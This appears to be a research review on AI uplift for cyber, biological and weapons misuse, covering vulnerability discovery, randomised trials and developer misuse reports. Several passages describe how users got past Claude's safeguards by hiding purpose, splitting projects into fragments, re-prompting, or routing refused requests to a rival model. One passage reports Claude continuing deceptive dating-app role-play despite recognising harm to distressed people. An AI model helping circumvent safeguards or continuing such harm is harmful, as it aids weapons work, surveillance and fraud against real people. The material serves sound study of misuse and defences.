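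Flaws found with AI seem about as attractive to attackers as other flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of the year, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. AI has also made it harder to tell which public exploits are real. Peterson's *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (2026) says that fake AI-written exploits are common after a prominent flaw becomes public, and that many supposed exploits contain no exploit code.

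### Finding flaws and fixing them

Microsoft's monthly updates show what a rich company can do with these tools. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the October release covered 1,415 flaws, 85 of them critical. Before June the average was about 100 a month, so Microsoft fixed roughly 14 months' worth at once. Attackers had already used only one of the flaws. As far as anyone knows, people who wanted the flaws fixed were the first to find nearly all the others.

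Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects that have few people to fix flaws. Since April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected organisations access to Mythos to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and records them in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contrasted 37,966 findings with 217 fixes.

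The 217 fixes shouldn't be compared with the 37,966 total, because most of that total were candidates that nobody had yet checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, and that Anthropic had disclosed 5,087. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the disclosed flaws, compared with 0.6% of all the candidates. By the end of November, 629 patches had been confirmed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), which is about 12% of the 5,087.

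The ledger also leaves out some benefits. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without appearing in it. Even so, about seven in eight of the flaws that Anthropic disclosed to open-source projects had no confirmed patch. Over the same months, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where it has the staff and doesn't need outside permission.

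Maintainers have to check whether each report describes a real vulnerability before they can fix anything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning tool did not. VulnCheck argues that such tools shift the work of checking onto maintainers, who have the least time for it.

### Attack or defence

Most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, according to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). Defenders can also search their own code and settings before anyone attacks. AISI staff spent two weeks using models to look for mistakes in the institute's own cloud system, and found and fixed several real ones. Each repair is permanent, and Cisco's research unit Talos expects the surge of discoveries to level off once AI has worked through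 the old code. That forecast depends on new code containing fewer mistakes or on someone checking it before release.

An attacker's work, however, is easier to automate. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out that an exploit either works or doesn't, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from. Defenders often have no such signal, and a bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon therefore thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

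Slow patching increases the risk from AI that helps attackers find flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of independently finding a certain flaw during the 90 days its maintainers have to fix it. If AI makes attackers search three times as fast, the chance rises to $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. Cutting the period to 30 days brings it back to 10%, provided that the maintainers can fix the flaw in that time.

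*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time Anthropic waits before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Projects that can't patch a serious flaw within 30 days will be worse off, because attackers will be able to read about the flaw before it is fixed.

Martin (2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation of software flaws rise in line with discoveries (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new (*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In one week of September, sensors recorded attempts to use flaws published as long ago as 2017, according to data displayed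 by Zero Day Clock.

On this evidence, patching is the bottleneck. AI has helped defenders most where the same organisation finds the flaw, writes the patch and installs it. Attackers have gained mainly by exploiting old, unrepaired weaknesses faster and more cheaply, which doesn't require a model that can find zero-days. That could change once models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra are available without safeguards, since the Zero Energy runs show that such a model can find a route through a network even when nobody has left one open.

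After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Exposing fewer systems is good advice for almost anyone. Patching within hours leaves little time to check that the patch works, which is the risk Chismon described. Organisations will therefore need faster ways to test patches and undo bad ones.

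## Trials that compare people with and without a model

The newest models can break into a practice network by themselves, so the skill of the person who starts them hardly matters. In a laboratory, somebody still has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand. A model's own score on a biology test leaves all this out. It also leaves out how well the same person would have done with a search engine. Uplift depends on both:

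$$\text{uplift} = p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{internet}},$$

where the two terms are the shares of people who succeed with a model and with ordinary internet access alone. Even a model with a perfect score provides no uplift if people can't act on its answers, or if they would have succeeded anyway.

A randomised trial measures how well people do a task with and without a model. Researchers recruit one pool of people, randomly choose who gets a model, and give everyone the same task. If the groups are large enough, differences in talent and motivation tend to even out. The comparison group keeps its internet access because people without a model would normally use the internet.

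### The Virology Capabilities Test

Much of the concern about biology stems from the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed) but exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 172 of the questions require a model to interpret images as well as text.

To get a question right, a person or model must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. The virologists averaged about 22%, compared with about 6% at best for blind guessing. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but not ask colleagues or models. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). By April 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 57.4% for Mythos Preview.

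As long as models did worse than experts on such tests, companies could use the scores to help rule out serious risk. METR points out that this no longer works. But a high score doesn't show that a novice could do anything new with the model, so researchers turned to trials with people.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, each either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

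On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, which was higher than the experts' score. Across all the tasks, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report that models made people 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) is 2.63 to 6.87.

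This uplift is large, but a model can do many of these tasks alone. Someone who knows no virology can paste in a question and submit the model's answer. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using models scored 25.3%.

Models gave no advantage on one set of tasks, where people scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone working on those tasks had received the key scientific paper, so perhaps much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right information. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result hard to interpret. Only ten people answered the written questions, so the study covers a much wider range of questions than of people.

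### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding trial, run by the non-profit Active Site. In summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked independently in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no biology teaching.

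The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

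Most experts had expected a clear benefit. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the outcome. The median forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

The trial does not rule out that forecast as a ratio, but makes it very unlikely in percentage points. The forecasters expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the confidence interval. They expected a gain of 15 percentage points, but a rough calculation from the counts gives a range from about 10 points worse with a model to about 7 points better.

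The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for a success rate of 18.8% without models. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

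Results on the individual tasks hint at a modest effect. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference is significant, but excluding people who dropped out makes the groups less comparable. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that models multiply success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

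In the model group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, even though interpreting photographs should have been one of the models' strengths. A novice can, for example, upload a photo of a dish of cells and ask whether they look healthy. Participants who uploaded more images were no better at growing cells, but this isn't strong evidence that images were useless, because the people who struggled most may have uploaded the most. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. To measure what visual skill adds, a trial would have to randomly assign some people to a model that can't process images, and nobody has done this. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test in which models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. The test will help show how well models interpret messy results,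 but it doesn't measure uplift.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that a lack of tacit knowledge, the kind people acquire only by practice, explained at most part of the poor results.

Before the hands-on part of the DNA task, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them also requested wrong materials and used them. Only 29 people ended up with a combination that could have worked, and 12 completed the task. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% obtained by counting all 56.

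The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift, but people who get past one obstacle may fail at the next. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of participants with a model to complete all three tasks in a 2026 repeat.

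There is little other evidence from real laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done such work. According to Hong and colleagues, the earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants each, too few to detect anything but an enormous effect.

### Planning an attack on paper

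Researchers can test attack planning without a laboratory, because the participants only write. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

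The institute compared seven developers and listed no such trial for the other six, but OpenAI had run one in early 2024. In it, 50 biologists and 50 students worked with or without GPT-4, and OpenAI found no statistically significant effect.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

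| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average fatal mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a comparison group of six who had only the internet, but even their best protocol contained two fatal mistakes. A protocol with two fatal mistakes fails just as one with seven does, so the average number of fatal mistakes can drop considerably before anyone becomes more likely to succeed. The chance of success could then rise abruptly, as success rates did on AISI's practice networks.

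The table also shows how noisy such small trials are. People using Opus 4.6 made more mistakes than those using Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.6 was the newer model. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours and the later groups had three, which may explain part of the difference. The biologists don't seem to have added much to Mythos Preview's own work, although five runs are too few to be sure.

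Anthropic also asked ten biologists to plan a biological catastrophe with Mythos Preview's help. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The exercise had no comparison group, so it can't measure how much the model helped.

### Attacks on computer systems

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial on computer attacks, which the research organisation RAND ran for AISI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and gave 157 people three practice attacks, each a chain of steps. Half the participants could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

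Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without a model. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. Models helped novices most with the first steps, perhaps by teaching them the basics or giving them the confidence to continue.

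Unlike the laboratory trial, this one left the models' safeguards on. Half the people with models ran into refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. Someone using a model without safeguards would have lost less time.

Newer models had surpassed these results before RAND published them in May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the models available in April. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than \$20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person did little except deal with stalled programs.

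Nobody has repeated the trial with novices using such an agent, but those who can install it would very likely succeed at these particular challenges. However, the practice targets had no active defenders. In one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had done to the target, so the times and costs may be slightly too low.

A hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box gave different results. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams, and reports that the AI teams completed significantly more challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that experienced teams gained the most, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. Aguirre and colleagues found hints of the opposite. Their trial is better evidence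 of cause and effect because access to a model was assigned at random, whereas the contest's AI and human-only teams may have differed from the start.

### Programming a robot dog

The simulated drone tests had no human participants, but Anthropic has run one small trial in which people worked with a physical robot. For *Project Fetch* (2025), it randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. In August 2025 the teams had one day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with its ordinary controller, then with their own software, and finally without a human steering it.

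The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot dog and its sensors. The other team had discarded the easiest method because of incorrect information online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Neither team got the dog to bring back the ball on its own.

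A comparison of two teams provides very little evidence. Even if Claude had been useless, the team that had it would have come out ahead about half the time. Because teammates work together, the trial provides two observations rather than eight, and with one team on each side, it can't show how much two equally equipped teams would have differed. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them down more than it would slow people who had never relied on it.

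In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

| | Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | Lines of code written in all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
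| Opus 4.7 alone (average of three runs) | under 10 minutes | 1,045 |

Ten months earlier, Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Opus 4.7 still couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back, although a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did.

The second phase had no new human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. But when a model does a task in minutes and the person only has to approve its commands, almost anyone who couldn't have done the task before gains a great deal. The speed advantage is also far too large to be just a difference between two teams. It applies to connecting to a robot that somebody else had built, tracking its position and detecting a ball.

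### Why the trials disagree

RAND's participants failed at challenges that an agent solved a few months later because their models were older. The two trials of biology novices used models of the same generation, so model age can't explain why their results differed. In one, participants only had to give correct answers on a screen. In the other, they had to turn answers into living cells and working DNA, and a mistake at any stage could ruin the rest of the work.

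A longer trial can lower or raise the measured uplift. Participants in the laboratory had up to 156 hours, far more than anyone in the computer-based study. Extra time lets people without a model catch up, which reduces uplift. But eight weeks may have been too short for most novices to finish all three tasks, so a longer trial might have revealed a difference.

Many participants also used the models badly. In computer-based tasks, novices often scored lower than the models they used. In the laboratory, people who used models more heavily did no better at growing cells. A determined attacker might get better at using a model over several months. But the laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

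All these trials used models that newer ones have since overtaken, including Mythos Preview. If a 2025 model helped novices with a task, a better model will probably help them at least as much, unless its safeguards stop it. But a 2025 trial that found no clear benefit is much less reassuring about the models of late 2026.

Trials are too slow to keep up with model releases. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost \$1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR says the main constraint is finding people who can run such studies, more than money. It proposes a large trial about every six months, with cheaper tests of each new model in between. This schedule would work for models that a developer can restrict after release, but not for open-weight models.

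More frequent trials with novices would still leave out experts. None of the laboratory trials included trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and already have the practical skills that novices lack. METR wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. Until then, the best evidence on experts comes from protocols they wrote on paper.

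## Misuse that developers found on their own services

Weapons engineers and intelligence officers don't volunteer for uplift trials, but some of them use commercial AI models, and the company that runs a model can see what they ask it to do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish reports on such users. The cases that best show coding, imagery and spatial reasoning used together come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers activity the company found between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission).

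### From a suspicious account to a published case

Investigations can start with an automated alert or a tip. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request about a virus, and Anthropic's staff then looked into who had sent it. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, told Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

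The investigators then try to identify who is behind the account, using the conversations, account data and public records. They state how confident they are in some of their conclusions. For example, they have high confidence that two units building surveillance tools had ties to Iran's domestic security forces, but low confidence that a user recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, sometimes shares information with governments or other companies, and publishes some of the cases.

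Anthropic describes the published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they aren't typical misuse. Nearly all of them involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The stronger Fable and Mythos models come up only in a distillation case. When the company writes that it "disrupted" a weapons project, it means it banned every account it could link to the people involved, so their work may have continued without Claude.

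### Weapons and targeting

An Iran-linked user had Claude help build a program that compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces. The program drew on public ship and aircraft identifiers, commercial satellite-imagery services and websites that reveal naval movements. It also built a list of US personnel from the captions of public military photographs. Claude supplied code, analysis and a catalogue of known flaws in shipboard equipment. Anthropic reports no refusals and no attack that used the handbooks. It banned the account and warned government authorities, but the user presumably still has the handbooks and the program.

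The names came from captions, not faces, and the satellite part was scripts for requesting images. Anthropic doesn't say that Claude interpreted any pictures. So this was mainly coding skill applied to a spatial problem, using public information.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance and control software for weapons. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The group ran several copies of Claude Code at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's work. According to Anthropic, safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through because the group hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions.

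The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since the engineers were asking Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but it saw only a limited part of the programme. The long-range missile was a stated goal, and nothing suggests that it came close to a launch. Before the ban, the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so the ban did not disable it.

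In the third case, a small team of Russia-based freelancers began building a swarm of explosive drones in mid-May 2026. Claude wrote and tested the software that let the drones share information, steer towards a target by camera and determine when to detonate. The team also trained an image-recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly". One of the target categories was "person", and the design allowed a drone to attack without human approval.

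Anthropic saw the team run simulations and load code onto real circuit boards, but it mentions no drone flights and no refusals by Claude. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the team did only ordinary freelance work, so a check on any of those eight would have found nothing wrong. Claude Code had saved its work directly into the team's own files, so banning the accounts doesn't remove it. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes of "Russian drones designed to select human targets", but Anthropic's simulated drone tests, published at the same time, suggest that such a design can be far from software that reliably hits a moving target.

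The last of the four is software for planning attacks on air defences. A China-based user, whom Anthropic believes to be a military researcher, built about 16 connected modules with Claude's help and took them through 12 versions. The software calculated what an opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work, then ranked targets and assigned aircraft to them over several days. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and major air bases.

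Anthropic does not report any refusals in this case, or any use of the software by armed forces. The user had also connected the software to a model running on an internal network, so after the ban they could keep using the software with that model, though it was perhaps a weaker one.

Claude's own ability to interpret pictures seems to have mattered little in these four projects. In the drone case, Claude helped build a system that recognises targets, which takes programming skill and suitable footage. A developer that monitored only for suspicious images would have missed nearly all of this misuse.

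Anthropic also notes that the people developing weapons already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware, so these cases are not evidence that someone who started with neither could build a guided rocket.

### A phone network in Mali, and the work of analysts

A consultant in Mali, who probably worked independently for the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a working national surveillance platform. It covers all three of the country's mobile operators, which have about 25 million SIM cards between them. The platform collects call records, texts and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer when people are holding secret meetings. It can also write an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that feature.

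The figure of 25 million is the size of the networks, not the number of people under investigation, and one person may own several SIM cards. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case. Claude designed and wrote software but did not analyse the intercepted material, because the finished platform runs a local model on local computers. Banning the consultant stopped further engineering with Claude, but the platform stayed in operation. Bans are least useful against this kind of misuse, because the user no longer needs the model once the software works.

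Other surveillance operations used Claude for their daily reading and writing, so a ban at least interrupted them. A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. In the Syrian case, a user who spoke no Arabic searched material from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people who might be persuaded to inform on Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote messages to these people in Syrian dialect and translated their replies as they came in. The user also had Claude locate Uyghur businesses in Syria.

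In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI has so far made state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The published cases mostly fit that view, since the targets are familiar ones such as Tibetans, Falun Gong members and Iranian dissidents. Cheaper searching ought to also expose people whom nobody would previously have bothered to look for. The cases do include private citizens, but they don't show whether an office with human analysts would have had time for them.

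### An espionage campaign and 832 banned accounts

The cyberattacks in the September report did more documented damage than the weapons projects. In the most extensive campaign, a group whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage attacked Ukrainian and European government bodies, defence companies and diplomats. Its AI agents researched targets, ran the phishing (messages that trick people into handing over access), sorted stolen data and kept the group's malware working as defenders learned to detect it. People chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions.

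Anthropic's count of more than 20 organisations includes some that the group only scanned or planned to attack, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the campaign "hit" that many. The confirmed thefts include email from at least eight organisations, more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority, and the complete development software for a drone's vision system. The group spent several days working out how the drone product was built. Anthropic mentions no refusals. It banned the accounts but couldn't recover the stolen data.

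*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a better source on what ordinary attackers do with AI than one such campaign. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done, matched it to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together ratings of how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact.

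Of the 832 accounts, 67% used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. In the September report, AI agents directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations. The two sets of cases cover only partly overlapping periods, so attackers may have changed their habits. But much of the difference must come from selection, because Anthropic picked the September cases for being unusual.

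Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of this. How much better would it have to be to explain everything? The ratio of risky to other accounts in the data is

$$\frac{\text{risky accounts found}}{\text{other accounts found}} = \frac{N_r}{N_o} \times \frac{d_r}{d_o},$$

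where $N_r$ and $N_o$ are the true numbers of risky and other accounts, and $d_r$ and $d_o$ are the chances that Anthropic catches an account of each kind and documents it well enough to include. The left side rose from 0.50 to 1.28. If the true mix of users stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching risky accounts, relative to the others, between one half of the year and the next. That is a big improvement, so some of the rise is probably real, but the published figures can't settle how much.

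Guru and colleagues report that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but their scoring gives such techniques extra weight, which weakens the finding. More surprisingly, technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. This fits the idea that a model can supply some of the skill an attacker lacks, although an account's score doesn't predict whether its attacks succeed.

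Other developers describe a similar trend. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series from the company's threat intelligence group, reported that attackers were getting more done with AI in research, deception and malware development. By May, Google described use on an "industrial scale". *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) says the September edition found attackers using AI agents in live operations and stealing access to paid AI services. Anthropic found the same kind of theft in a month-long campaign against European political organisations, which one activist hacker ran entirely on other customers' stolen access keys. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and used some of the stolen data to build a search engine where people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name.

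Google's reports have an advantage over Anthropic's because they draw on Google's work helping companies that attackers have broken into, as well as on activity in its Gemini models. Investigators working with a victim can see damage that isn't visible to a model's developer.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), from February, puts less weight on autonomy and stresses that people combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, sometimes using several models in one operation. The full text, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes scammers who used ChatGPT to write livelier messages with fewer signs of a non-native speaker. This use is much less dramatic than having a model run an intrusion. It may also be far more common, but none of these reports gives the numbers needed to check.

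### A virus request that went to a rival model

In May 2026, a request for help with a grant application triggered Anthropic's classifier, which blocked every exchange connected with the application. The proposed research aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immune defences. Such work can also help people develop vaccines. The application looked civilian, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

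The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developers knew these customers disliked Claude's refusals, so they had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI developers and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The platform's developers then added an automatic check so that questions Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

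Anthropic doesn't report what the other models answered, so the case shows that the researchers took blocked requests to other models, but not that they got the help they wanted. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit papers or reports on it that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases meant to cause harm.

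Blocking worked better against a researcher who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger Claude models stopped this kind of work, so the researcher spent weeks with two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models provided mostly clerical help. The effect of a block evidently depends on the best model the person can still use, and the chikungunya platform had a competitor's model ready.

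Three other cases show the limits of the classifiers. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It did so because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two projects on toxins also went ahead almost unhindered. The classifier is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons, whereas the people running these projects were experts designing new molecules that could become medicines or poisons.

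Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This suggests that blocking everyone at such institutions would mostly stop legitimate research. The company rarely describes the harmless activity surrounding its cases.

### Open requests and fragments

Throughout the report, Claude often refused requests that openly stated a harmful purpose but often helped with parts of the same projects.

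| Who was using Claude | What Claude refused | What Claude did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer of malware aimed at Iranians | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Smaller pieces of the same project |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Much of the surveillance software |
| User recruiting informants in Syria | Covert interrogation, fake identities on a large scale | Profiles of vulnerable people, recruitment messages |
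| Chinese police academy student | A report on controlling dissent, at first | After new prompts, a report naming ten private citizens for "control" |
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | Broadcast scripts and articles |
| Studio behind deceptive dating apps | Almost nothing | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks |

The nine-in-ten figure comes from one user, and Anthropic doesn't say how many requests it is based on. Anthropic also gives no matching figure for the fragments, saying only that safeguards performed less consistently on them. A gap in that direction is believable, since tests with combined models in 2024 had already shown that people could split harmful projects this way, but its size is unknown.

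Some of these failures come from missing information. A Russian buyer sourcing restricted goods asked for price quotes and supplier lists. These requests look mundane unless someone reads them together, so a developer has to look across the whole account to catch the buyer. Other failures happened even though the information was available. The dating apps used more than 4,700 invented people to talk to at least 25,000 real ones, and the instructions looked like ordinary role-play. In a few of the sampled exchanges, including some where the person disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning and could have stopped, but it stayed in character.

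Refusals also look less important because, in two cases, they delayed the user only a little. After being refused, the police academy student tried again and got the ten names, and the radio operation attributed its accusations to anonymous sources.

### Checking the developers' claims

In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking questions. Combs also mentions a broader accusation that AI companies spread panic to show off how powerful their models are.

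The complaint about verification is right for most of the cases described here. Anthropic hasn't published the conversations, and in the biology cases it also withheld the names of countries and institutions. News coverage doesn't add much, since five articles that repeat Anthropic's findings still amount to a single source. For instance, The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) retells the drone case and attributes the findings to Anthropic.

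Other parts of the report are easier to check. For many of the cyberattacks and influence campaigns, Anthropic published server addresses, websites and account names, which security teams can compare with their own records. A few cases also have outside support:

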